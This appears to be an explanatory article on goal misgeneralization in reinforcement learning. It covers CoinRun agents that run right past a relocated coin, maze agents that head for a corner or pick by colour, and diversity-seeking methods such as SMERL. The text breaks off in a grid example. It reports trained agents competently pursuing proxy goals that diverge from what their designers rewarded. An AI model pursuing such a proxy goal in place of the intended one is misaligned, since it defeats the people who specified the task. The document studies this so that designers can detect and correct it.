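# Diversity-seeking training on goal misgeneralization tests such as CoinRun

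## What is ambiguous about CoinRun when the coin never moves?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software acts, a program scores the outcome with a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the software to earn more reward. The same rewards can fit more than one goal. If a coin always lies at the right-hand end of a video game level, a reward for getting the coin is also a reward for getting to that end, and the designers may not find out which goal their system learned until somebody moves the coin. Diversity-seeking training is a family of methods meant to recover both goals from the same training data, so that the designers can pick the one they intended. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from image and text classifiers. In reinforcement learning, a standard test case is CoinRun, a small platform game.

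### The game

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun to study memorization, where agents that had mastered ten levels of a game would often fail on the eleventh. The agent in CoinRun is a character that runs and jumps. Its policy, the rule for choosing its next action from what it observes, is a neural network that takes the picture on the screen as input. A level is one layout of platforms and hazards, and an episode is one attempt at a level.

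The character starts each episode at the far left. A single coin lies at the far right, with stationary and moving obstacles in between. Touching an obstacle kills the character. The episode ends when the character dies, gets the coin, or reaches 1,000 time steps, and only the coin gives a reward. A generator builds each level from a seed number, so researchers can create as many levels as they want and test an agent on levels it has never encountered.

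Later experiments mostly use the version of CoinRun in Procgen, a suite of procedurally generated games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) described in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. The hazards in CoinRun are saws, enemies that pace back and forth, and chasms. The Procgen version is significantly harder than the first release because it no longer paints the character's velocity onto the image.

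CoinRun is ambiguous without modification because its standard rules put the coin at the right-hand end of every level. We call these fixed-coin levels.

### What happens when the coin moves

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) trained agents on 100,000 fixed-coin levels for 200 million time steps. The agents got a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. The paper then tested them, with no further training, on random-coin levels, which are the same game with the coin at a random place that the character can reach.

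The agents still avoided the hazards and reached the right-hand end, but they generally ran straight past the coin. Missing the coin does not end the episode, so an agent can reach the end with hundreds of time steps left. In their paper *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) show an agent they trained in the same way jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin sits in plain view behind it.

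Such an agent collects some coins on random-coin levels because a coin often happens to lie on its route. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with ten training seeds and then made the coin invisible. The agents' average reward barely changed. An agent that was heading for the coin should do much worse when it cannot see it, so this is good evidence that the agents collected most of the coins by accident. In a similar comparison, Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that treats the coin as invisible would have, so the coin may have had a small influence on the route.

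### A competent failure

This result is called *goal misgeneralization*, which means that an agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues a proxy goal instead of the intended one. The intended goal is what the designers reward and want the agent to pursue everywhere, which in CoinRun is getting the coin. A proxy goal is a different goal that earns the same reward in training, in this case reaching the right-hand end of the level.

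An agent can also fail in new conditions by losing its competence. The conference slides for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* illustrate this with a CoinRun agent that sees the game with altered contrast, and compare it with goal misgeneralization. Both failures lower the reward, so a low score on random-coin levels alone cannot show which one occurred. Telling them apart requires looking at what the agent did instead of getting the coin.

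Shah, Varma and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of reaching the intended goal in the new conditions, or at least need only a little extra training to do so. CoinRun agents plausibly meet this condition, since a policy that can cross a whole level can usually cross half of one. On this definition, "pursuing a goal" describes only behaviour, so the network need not represent a goal or desire one.

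Langosco and colleagues also define goal misgeneralization formally, by comparing two explanations of the path $\tau$ that an agent takes through a level. Let $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ be the probability of that path under a policy aimed at some reward function, averaged over many candidate reward functions. Let $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ be its probability under an arbitrary rule for choosing actions. A policy misgeneralizes its goal when its test reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average over its paths. In a small grid maze, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy walking to the goal's old location was goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for a policy that became lost when its starting point changed. The calculation is intractable in large environments, and for CoinRun the diagnosis relies on watching the agents and on comparisons like the invisible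 coin.

The reward was correct, since the designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so. Shah, Varma and colleagues describe the feedback as underspecified, whereas in other well-known failures it is incorrect.

### Why more levels do not help

A little notation makes the ambiguity exact. Let $R$ be the reward function that gives 1 when the agent first gets the coin and 0 otherwise. Let $R'$ give 1 when the agent first reaches the right-hand end and 0 otherwise. (Using 10 in place of 1 changes nothing that matters here.) The value of a policy $\pi$ on a level $\theta$ is the reward it can expect to collect there:

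$$V^{R}(\pi;\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the game state at time step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes earlier rewards count more.

On a fixed-coin level, getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end are the same event. Armstrong and colleagues state the consequence directly: $R = R'$ on these levels. It follows that

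$$V^{R}(\pi;\theta) = V^{R'}(\pi;\theta) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi \text{ and every fixed-coin level } \theta.$$

$R$ and $R'$ are equal for bad policies as well as good ones. If a researcher replaced $R$ with $R'$ before training, the algorithm would receive the same rewards at every step and, with the same random seed, produce the same network. So nothing in the training makes it a network trained to reach the coin rather than the end of the level. Adding another hundred thousand fixed-coin levels would not change this, because the two rewards agree on those levels too.

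Testing on new fixed-coin levels does not resolve the ambiguity either. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) points out that if two classifiers are both near-perfect on one source of data, their predictions on it are nearly identical, so new samples from that source cannot distinguish them. Similarly, an agent could get the coin on every unseen fixed-coin level, and its designers would still not know what it will do when the coin is somewhere else.

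In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. This condition is weaker than $R = R'$, but it still guarantees that the level never gives a training signal against optimal pursuit of the proxy goal. Every fixed-coin level is non-distinguishing for the goals of getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end. The researchers' proposed method depends on training in levels that distinguish the two goals, and they acknowledge that a designer who has no such levels before deployment may need different assumptions.

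### Why the right-hand end wins

Because $R$ and $R'$ are equal, training could produce either goal. The network and the training algorithm must therefore explain why agents so reliably end up at the wall, since they make some solutions easier to reach than others.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that a proxy goal can be easier to learn because it brings rewards more often or because it depends on simpler features of what the agent observes. $R$ and $R'$ give their single reward at the same moment, so frequency cannot matter here, but simplicity plausibly does. To reach the right-hand end, a policy has to recognize hazards and keep moving in one direction. A coin-seeking policy has to do nearly all of that and also find the coin in the picture and steer towards it.

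Classifier experiments show how strong a preference for simple features can be. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built images by stacking a handwritten digit on a photograph. One class paired a zero with a car, and the other paired a one with a truck. Either half was enough, or nearly enough, to identify the class, but the networks relied on the digit alone, and scrambling the photographs had no effect on their answers. One of the same network designs reached 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs, so the photographs were not too hard to classify.

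One might hope that enough data would eventually push a network off the simple feature. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain when this hope is reasonable. They model a learner as choosing the hypothesis $p$ with the lowest total cost

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits it takes to describe the hypothesis, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $D(p)$ is the average penalty per example for fitting the data imperfectly. A complicated hypothesis that fits better will win once $N$ is large enough for its better fit to outweigh its longer description. Now apply this to two hypotheses about CoinRun:

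$$\text{cost}_{\text{coin}} - \text{cost}_{\text{end}} = \left(L_{\text{coin}} - L_{\text{end}}\right) + N\left(D_{\text{coin}} - D_{\text{end}}\right)$$

On fixed-coin levels, the coin and the right-hand end fit equally well as goals, so the second bracket is zero and $N$ drops out. If the right-hand end is simpler to describe, it remains favored however many levels the agent plays. Marty and colleagues tested their account on altered images of digits, so its extension to a game-playing policy is argued rather than shown by experiment.

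The rule that the simpler goal wins is also less reliable than it sounds, because what looks simple to a person may not be simple for a network. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It usually went to the gem, apparently preferring colour to shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents on a simplified version of that game. They concluded that the agents were detecting the object through one colour channel, that the choice of channel was arbitrary, and that retraining with only a different random seed could change the preference. The CoinRun failure recurs more consistently across seeds, but simplicity alone would not have been enough to predict it with confidence.

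### Learning several hypotheses and choosing one

If the training data fit two goals, one response is to learn more than one answer from them. Lee and colleagues developed this idea for classifiers. In their running example, every cow in the labelled photographs stands on grass and every camel stands on sand. A classifier that recognizes the animal gets every label right, and so does one that recognizes the background. Each classifier is a *hypothesis*, meaning a learned classifier, reward function or policy that fits the training data.

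Their procedure has two stages. *Diversification* trains several hypotheses together. Each must fit the labelled photographs, and training also pushes them to differ on unlabelled photographs, some of which show cows on sand. *Disambiguation* then chooses one hypothesis using a little extra information. The correct label for a single cow in the desert is enough.

An ordinary ensemble also trains several networks, but it uses them differently. In the version that Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, $M$ networks start from different random settings, train independently, and contribute equally to one combined prediction:

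$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(y \mid x)$$

Averaging an ensemble of independently trained networks does little to resolve the ambiguity in CoinRun. The networks tend to share the same preference for simple features. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues found that ensembles trained on their datasets still relied only on the simplest feature, so five CoinRun networks might well all learn to "go right". Even if an ensemble did contain both goals, averaging would hide the difference between them. If one network rewards reaching the coin and another rewards reaching the right-hand end, their average reward is one half both for a character that has just reached a coin in mid-level and for one standing at the end with the coin behind it.

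In CoinRun, the labelled data are fixed-coin levels with their rewards, and the unlabelled data are pictures from random-coin levels without rewards. Diversification should ideally return $R$ and $R'$ as separate hypotheses, and a person could then look at a picture or two and choose between them. Armstrong and colleagues, writing for the company Aligned AI, reported in 2023 that they had solved the CoinRun problem along these lines, and they knew of no earlier use of diversification in reinforcement learning. Because $R$ and $R'$ are equal on fixed-coin levels, the approach needs information from outside those levels, which it gets first from pictures in which the two goals differ and then from the person's choice.

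## How many different goals fit the same training levels?

People usually name two possible goals in CoinRun, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end, and in 2023 Armstrong and colleagues obtained exactly two reward hypotheses that matched them. Other goals earn the same reward on fixed-coin levels. An agent might be heading for the wall at the end of the level, or it might just move right whenever it can. The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* lists another goal, picking up the coin and then going to the end. Getting the coin ends the episode, so even random-coin levels would not show whether an agent had the second half of that goal. A method that returns two hypotheses must leave out some of these goals, and an agent may learn one of those left out.

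### Coin, wall or direction

*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) suggested that CoinRun agents learn to go right because "right" is such a simple rule for choosing actions. The 2022 version of the paper, by Langosco and colleagues, looked more closely by testing two parts of the agent separately.

The agents learned through an *actor-critic* algorithm. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates the value of the current state, meaning the discounted reward that the agent can expect from there on. Only the actor plays the game, and the critic's job is to help train it. After each action, the algorithm compares the outcome with the critic's estimate. In its simplest form the comparison is

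$$A_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward and $V$ is the critic's estimate. If $A_t$ is positive, the action turned out better than the critic predicted, and the algorithm makes the actor more likely to repeat it in similar states. In these agents, the actor and the critic share the layers that process the image and then have separate outputs.

The critic's estimates train the actor, so one might expect both to learn the same goal. To find out what raises the critic's estimates, Langosco and colleagues collected them for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. The lack of a significant difference is stronger evidence about the critic's goal than the high estimates near the end, which are unsurprising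 because the reward is close there on fixed-coin levels. The researchers also mapped how much each pixel influenced the estimate. The end wall had at least as much influence as the coin, although the maps could not rule out some influence from the coin.

They then tested the actor on levels with an end wall that the character can walk through. In a typical episode, the critic's value estimate peaked when the character was just to the left of the wall, so an actor that followed the critic's values would stop at the wall or come back to it. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

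Three goals that look identical on fixed-coin levels therefore predict different behaviour elsewhere:

| Goal | Random-coin level | Permeable end wall |
|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| Be at the end wall | Passes the coin and stays at the wall | Stops at the wall or returns to it |
| Move right | Passes the coin and pushes against the wall | Goes through the wall |

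The actor's behaviour matches the goal "move right", while the critic's estimates match "be at the end wall". Tests on random-coin levels alone could not have distinguished these two goals.

The wall test does not quite rule out $R'$, the reward for first reaching the right-hand end. $R'$ is given only once, so a character that has already touched the wall loses no reward by walking on. The 114 crossings are evidence against a goal of staying at the wall, and "move right" is the simplest description of them. A level that ends on the left would be a better test, since an agent whose goal is to reach the end should then go left.

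### What counts as a complete set

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes "all the goals that fit" more exact with a definition based on utility functions, which play the same role here as reward functions. A set of training environments $S$ is *goal-environment ambiguous* between two utility functions, $U$ and $\tilde U$, if both have the same optimal policies in every environment in $S$. As with $R$ and $R'$, a training process that may return any capable agent optimal for $U$ on $S$ can then return one that pursues $\tilde U$. The paper proves that this agent misgeneralizes if every policy optimal for $\tilde U$ does very badly by $U$ in some environment outside $S$.

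On this definition, a complete set of hypotheses for an intended goal $U$ would be

$$\mathcal{C}(S) = \left\{\tilde U : \Pi^*_{\tilde U}(\sigma) = \Pi^*_{U}(\sigma) \text{ for every } \sigma \in S\right\},$$

where $\Pi^*_U(\sigma)$ is the set of policies that are optimal for $U$ in environment $\sigma$. The set is infinite, but many of its members are duplicates for practical purposes. Doubling every reward, for example, gives a new function and changes no behaviour. A usable list needs only one member for each way of behaving on the levels that the agent might meet later. How long that list is depends on which levels people think of. Until somebody thinks of a permeable wall, "be at the wall" and "move right" look like one goal.

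The definition is also too strict for some purposes. For example, a reward for every step to the right might not belong to $\mathcal{C}(S)$, because its optimal policies may differ slightly from those that reach the coin fastest. But an agent that moves right and avoids hazards still gets nearly every coin in training, so the algorithm does little to change it. A practical list has to include goals that fit the training levels almost as well as the intended one.

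### Cheese or corner

The same researchers built three other tests from Procgen games. In the first, Maze I, the agent is rewarded for reaching cheese that, in training, is always in the top-right corner of a maze. When the cheese was somewhere else, the agent generally went to the corner. This looks like CoinRun, with "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner" as the two hypotheses.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, found that a network from this experiment had learned something more complicated. Langosco and colleagues had trained several networks, each with the cheese in a top-right region of a different size. For this network, the cheese could be anywhere in the top-right 5×5 squares. Mini and colleagues tested it on 5,239 mazes where the cheese was outside that region and the routes to the cheese and the top-right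 corner split at some point. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. In others it went to the corner, and occasionally to neither.

The network's choice depended on the maze. A statistical model predicted whether the network would reach the cheese using only the cheese's distance from the corner, its distance in steps from the fork in the route, and its straight-line distance from the fork. The model was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the network would reach the cheese. The straight-line distance from the fork improved the predictions even after the model accounted for the number of steps. A planner looking for the shortest path wouldn't use that distance, so the network was probably reacting to cheese that looked close.

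This suggests a third hypothesis, that the agent heads for the corner unless the cheese is near. It fits the training mazes perfectly, and it may even be the most natural of the three when the cheese can lie anywhere in a 5×5 region, because an agent that went only to the corner square would often miss it. A complete set of goals for Maze I would have to include the cheese, the corner (at least when the region is a single square), and a family of conditional goals that switch at different distances. The size of the training region also matters, since Mini and colleagues report that the networks trained with the cheese in a 1×1 or 2×2 region did not pursue it outside the top-right 5×5 squares.

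They also looked inside the network and found that eleven of the 128 channels at one layer tracked the position of the cheese. Changing a single activation in one of these channels was often enough to send the agent to a different place. So the network can represent where the cheese is even in a maze where the agent doesn't go to it. "Corner" and "cheese" are both incomplete descriptions of such a network, and if a method offered only those two hypotheses, neither would predict the agent's behaviour well.

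### Keys or chests

In the Keys and Chests game, the agent moves through a maze, picks up keys and spends one key on each chest it opens. Only opening a chest gives a reward. Koch and colleagues trained agents in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and tested them in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes they spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in their inventory at the top of the screen.

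The agent earns reward by opening chests. If it collects $k$ keys and has time to visit $c$ chests, it can open at most $\min(k, c)$ of them. In a maze with five keys and ten chests, each key lets the agent open another chest, but in a maze with ten keys and five chests, the last five keys are no use, and fetching them delays the reward.

In this case, unlike in CoinRun, the proxy is imperfectly correlated with the reward during training, because collecting a key and opening a chest are separate events. An agent that pursued only keys would open some chests by walking into them, but it would leave others closed and lose reward. The training data therefore contain some evidence against the pure proxy. In the comparison from the previous section, the term that grows with the number of examples is no longer zero, so more training could in principle correct the goal.

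Koch and colleagues describe what the agents learned as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. The goal "collect all the keys first, then open the chests" would explain much of the same behaviour. A complete set of candidate goals would include both of these, the intended goal, and other ways of weighting keys against chests. Some of these goals fit the training reward slightly worse than the intended goal does. A diversification method that demands a perfect fit to the training data may therefore discard the goal that agents tend to adopt, while a method that accepts a looser fit has many more candidates to consider.

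*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* discusses a similar case, in which an agent collects apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. Collecting only apples or only shields would not work in training, but an agent could do about equally well by always collecting both, by collecting shields only while monsters exist, or by collecting exactly five shields and then apples. Adding any condition that is always true in training to a goal that fits produces another goal that fits.

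### Colour or shape

Maze II is the game with the yellow gem and the red line from the previous section. The objects appear in random places, so the agent cannot use location as a proxy. In 102 tests, the agent chose by colour 89% of the time. The obvious hypotheses are that its goal is to reach yellow things or to reach lines.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek found a flaw in the original test. The game shrinks each picture from 512×512 to 64×64 pixels before the agent receives it, which made the red line invisible about half the time and the gem invisible about 20% of the time. The agent could often see only one of the two objects, so 89% probably overstates its preference for colour.

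Their simplified version has small mazes, pure colours and objects that stay visible. A training run took about 40 GPU minutes instead of 40 GPU hours, which made many repeats practical. They first trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. They tested each agent on the same 1,000 held-out mazes. An agent on its way to one object stepped on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so they counted an 80% choice rate as a full preference.

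Most of the agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment, but several competent agents had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line while others still preferred the gem. The researchers suggest this is because yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both. An agent that relies on the red channel can barely detect a green line and goes to the gem. One that relies on the green channel can detect both objects and goes to the line, which also has the shape it was trained to find.

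To test this, they trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, with many showing no strong preference. An agent's choice between those lines accounted for a little over half of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line ($R^2$ = 0.56), so the colour channel explains much of that preference, but not all of it. One agent preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem, which suggests it had learned something about shape as well.

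"Colour or shape" therefore leaves out the distinction that best explained these agents' behaviour. A complete set of hypotheses would need one for each colour channel, one for shape, and combinations of these, though even those might not be enough. The researchers trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only one colour channel carries any information, and expected this to remove the ambiguity. But these agents also split roughly evenly when offered a yellow line and a red gem, and the researchers could not explain why.

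### Are new random seeds enough?

If different seeds produce different goals, perhaps designers could find all the goals by training many times. The forum post proposes something similar, training a few hundred networks and analysing the solutions they reach. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's largest experiment shows how well this might work. They trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three colour channels, and gave each agent 11 different choices between two objects. Only one agent was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

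Suppose a goal appears in a fraction $p$ of training runs. The chance of missing it in $n$ independent runs is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is 1 in 512, then 100 runs would miss the goal 82% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding it would take about 1,530 runs. Koch and colleagues say one of their training runs takes about 30 GPU hours, so the same search in CoinRun would take roughly 46,000 GPU hours. Small experiments can also miss fairly common goals. If ten CoinRun seeds all produced agents that go right, a different goal could still appear in up to about 26% of runs, with 95% confidence.

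The main problem is that new seeds sample only the goals that the network and training algorithm already tend to learn, and more computing power would not change that. If fixed-coin training almost never produces coin-seeking, even a very large number of seeds is unlikely to produce it, although it fits the rewards perfectly and is the goal the designers want. Diversity-seeking training is meant to help by pushing hypotheses away from the usual solution.

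Training with different seeds also reveals different goals only if a test can separate them. On the training mazes, red-channel and green-channel agents both went to the yellow line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek could tell them apart because they tested the agents with red and green lines.

### Which goal an agent adopts

Brown and Young (2026) studied this question more systematically in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object with one of three colours and one of four shapes. Twelve agents trained on a single object and another 96 trained on one object and then a second, giving 108 agents in the main analysis. Brown and Young then tested each agent for 100 episodes on each of 276 pairs of objects, which included colours and shapes the agent had never encountered.

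An agent trained to reach one object ends up with something like a ranking of many objects. Brown and Young gave each object a score $s$ for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing object $A$ over object $B$ as $\sigma(s_A - s_B)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

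Shape usually influenced the ranking more than colour did. The cross was the strongest feature and black, the colour of the maze walls, was the weakest. An agent trained on a red cross mainly pursued crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mainly pursued red things. In Maze II, by contrast, colour had more influence than shape. The tiny pictures there may be part of the reason, but colour also dominated in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's clearer version, so the network design and the particular shapes probably matter too.

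Earlier training also left a mark. Agents continued to value features of their first goal after training on a second one. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about the new one. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of weights on its features. In a simplified version, where all features are equally easy to learn, training on a goal with features $\phi$ changes the weights from $w_0$ to

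$$w = w_0 + \frac{v - \phi \cdot w_0}{\lVert \phi \rVert^2}\,\phi,$$

where $v$ is the value that the goal has once training is finished. Take $v = 1$ and start with every weight at zero. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a weight of 0.5 each. If the agent trains on a red diamond first, red already has a weight of 0.5, so the red cross starts halfway to its final value. Training on it then adds only 0.25 to each of its features, which leaves red at 0.75 and cross at 0.25. Both agents reach red crosses reliably, but they should make different choices between a red ring and a blue cross.

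The full model, fitted to 298 agents including some that trained with distracting objects, identified the preferred object 87.7% of the time. A version using only the last training stage was right 77.3% of the time, and one using both stages without their order was right 87.1% of the time, so the order accounts for little of the overall variation. The evidence about individual agents is weaker than the evidence for these averages, because each training sequence had a single seed and the study used only one network design and one kind of maze.

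If this model is roughly right, infinitely many goals fit the training levels even in a simple maze, because any pair of weights on "red" and "cross" that adds up to 1 gives a red cross the same value. But these goals all lie on a line between two extremes, and a method that found "red" and "cross" as separate hypotheses would have found both ends. If more features predicted the reward, the method would need more hypotheses, roughly one per feature. Brown and Young varied only colours and shapes, so we cannot infer from their results how many features predict the reward in CoinRun, where the candidates also include a wall and a direction of movement.

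## Can methods that reward diverse behaviour find the coin-seeking policy?

Training with new random seeds finds only the goals that a network already tends to learn. Diverse-policy methods try to find others by training several policies together and rewarding them for behaving differently. If ordinary training keeps producing agents that run to the right, this reward might produce one that goes for the coin. However, on fixed-coin levels, the two behaviours can look exactly the same.

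*Diverse Policy Optimization for Structured Action Space* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes several families of these methods: evolutionary algorithms that maintain a varied collection of good policies, extra rewards for behaviour that is easy to tell apart, constrained optimization that seeks variety among near-optimal policies, and training a set of policies to cope with the worst possible reward. SMERL (structured maximum entropy reinforcement learning), a 2020 method, rewards distinguishable behaviour only in policies that already do well.

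### How SMERL works

In *One Solution is Not All You Need*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020) wanted an agent trained in a single environment to cope when that environment changed. They compared this to walking through a forest, where someone who remembers several paths can still get through when one is blocked.

SMERL trains one network to act as several policies by giving it an extra input, a code $z$. At the start of each episode, the algorithm draws $z$ at random from a small set of codes, usually five, and keeps it fixed throughout. The policy $\pi(a \mid s, z)$ gives the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ under code $z$, so each code can produce different behaviour.

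A second network, the discriminator, takes a state that the agent visited and estimates which code the agent was using. Its estimate $q(z \mid s)$ determines the diversity bonus:

$$\tilde r = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

Here $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing that code, which is 1/5 with five codes. If the state contains no information about the code, the discriminator's best estimate is also 1/5 and the bonus is zero. If the state identifies the code with certainty, the bonus is $\log 5$, or about 1.61. *Diversity is All You Need* (2018) used this kind of bonus to train varied skills without any task reward.

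SMERL combines the bonus with the task reward:

$$r_{\text{SMERL}} = r + \alpha \, \mathbb{1}\!\left[R(\pi_z) \ge R^* - \varepsilon\right] \tilde r$$

The first term, $r$, is the ordinary reward from the environment. $R(\pi_z)$ is the total reward that the policy with code $z$ earns in an episode, and $R^*$ is the best achievable total, which the researchers estimated by first training an ordinary agent. The bracket equals 1 if the policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of that best total and 0 otherwise. $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. In the main experiments, $\alpha$ was 10 and $\varepsilon$ was 10% of the ordinary agent's total.

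The condition in the bracket matters because the bonus is large. In one task, a simulated cheetah starts 3 units from its goal, and its reward at each step is minus its distance from the goal. The bonus can be 16 per step. If the algorithm gave the bonus unconditionally, a policy could get more reward by being recognizable than by reaching the goal.

### What the robot tests found

Kumar and colleagues tested SMERL on three simulated robots: the cheetah, a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper. After training, they put an obstacle in the robot's path, pushed one of its joints for a few time steps, or switched off some of its motors for up to 100 steps. They ran each of SMERL's five policies for one episode in the changed environment, chose the one that earned the most reward, and ran it five more times to get its score.

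Over three training seeds, SMERL did at least as well as a single ordinary policy for every robot and every kind of change, although in most tests all the methods failed under the largest changes. Five ordinary policies with the same selection step also beat a single ordinary policy in every case except the cheetah with an obstacle, so some of SMERL's advantage came from having five attempts. But SMERL did better than the five ordinary policies too, so the diversity bonus probably also helped.

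Results from one training run show what the selection step adds. These are the returns of the five cheetah policies under pushes of different strengths, where numbers closer to zero are better:

| Force | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −86.3 | −87.2 | −133.1 | −77.0 | −72.3 |
| 300 | −222.7 | −357.0 | −397.9 | −1238.7 | −424.1 |
| 500 | −868.9 | −528.3 | −283.7 | −1196.3 | −669.5 |
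| 900 | −1249.3 | −1238.3 | −1425.1 | −1264.4 | −1282.5 |

Policy 3 was the worst of the five with no push but the best at a force of 500, where its return was −284 and the average of the five was −709. Choosing among the policies helped much less at a force of 900, where all five did badly. In the obstacle tests with the same cheetah, policy 5 was the best at every height, so having the other four made no difference.

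Kumar and colleagues chose $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ using an obstacle of one particular height, so the cheetah's obstacle tests were not fully held out. SMERL is also hard to tune. In *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022) reproduced SMERL's on-off condition with their own measure of diversity, and found that the best bonus size for a set of ten policies produced no diversity in sets of other sizes.

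DOMiNO adjusts the balance between reward and diversity automatically. Its developers ran each of ten policies for ten episodes in a changed environment, then tested the best one for 40 more. With large changes, that policy earned 1.5 to 2 times as much reward as a single ordinary policy.

All of this evidence concerns robots that have to do the same task under new physical conditions. *AutoQD* (2025), a more recent method, treats it as natural for many policies in a diverse collection to fail after a substantial change, as long as some adapt well. A designer who wants a coin-seeking policy has a different problem, because the coin moves while the physics of the game stays the same.

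### Why the bonus does not favour a coin-seeker

Suppose SMERL has two codes and trains on fixed-coin levels. Code 1 produces a coin-seeker and code 2 produces a policy that moves right. Both avoid the hazards, take the same route and reach the coin at the same moment. Every state is then equally likely under either code, so the discriminator can do no better than 1/2, and the bonus is

$$\log \tfrac{1}{2} - \log \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.$$

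The algorithm gives a bonus when the policies for two codes take different routes, because the discriminator can then recognize the code from the character's position. The bonus doesn't depend on whether either policy is seeking the coin, so having both goals in the set adds nothing. Any coin-seeking policy could be replaced by one that follows the same route and ignores the coin, with no change in reward or bonus. Which one training produces therefore depends on which is easier for the network to learn, and in CoinRun that seems to be running right.

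A better discriminator would not solve this, and neither would a different measure of diversity on the same levels. Let $d_\pi(s,a)$ be how often policy $\pi$ visits state $s$ and takes action $a$ there. As Zahavy and colleagues note, the value of a policy under any reward function $r$ is, up to a constant factor,

$$\sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a).$$

If two policies have the same $d_\pi$ on fixed-coin levels, they have the same value under every reward function there. DOMiNO measures the distance between policies using the average features of the states they visit, so the distance between these two is zero. Any other bonus that depends only on what the policies do in training also fails to separate them.

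Newer methods do not necessarily avoid this problem. *Trajectory First* (2025) begins with an evolutionary search for varied, high-reward sequences of actions, then trains policies to reproduce them. The search can find many ways of crossing a level, but a fixed sequence of actions cannot depend on where the coin is, so whether the policies respond to the coin again depends on the second stage of training.

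Adding more codes may not help much either. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) proves that when a method uses the discriminator bonus without a task reward, the resulting skills do not, in general, include an optimal policy for every reward function, however many skills it learns. Beyond some number, new skills are copies of old ones. The theorem does not apply directly to SMERL, which adds a task reward, but it is a reason to doubt that a large enough set of codes would include every goal.

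Kumar and colleagues prove a guarantee for SMERL, under assumptions that include having at least as many codes as there are near-optimal policies. The guarantee covers a changed environment if the best policy there earns nearly the best return in the original environment and follows the same paths in both. A detour around an obstacle meets both conditions, since the agent could have taken the same detour before the obstacle was there. A coin-seeking policy meets the first condition because it gets every coin in training, but it fails the second because, as the designers intend, its path changes when the coin moves.

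### Two routes through a small grid

Different routes can still raise the score on random-coin levels, which makes the results easy to misread. For example, an agent starts at the bottom left of a grid with 2 rows and 5 columns, and in training the coin is always at the bottom right. Policy A walks along the bottom row, which takes 4 steps. Policy C goes up, along the top row and down again, which takes 6. If each step multiplies the reward by 0.99, C earns about 2% less than A, well within SMERL's 10% allowance.

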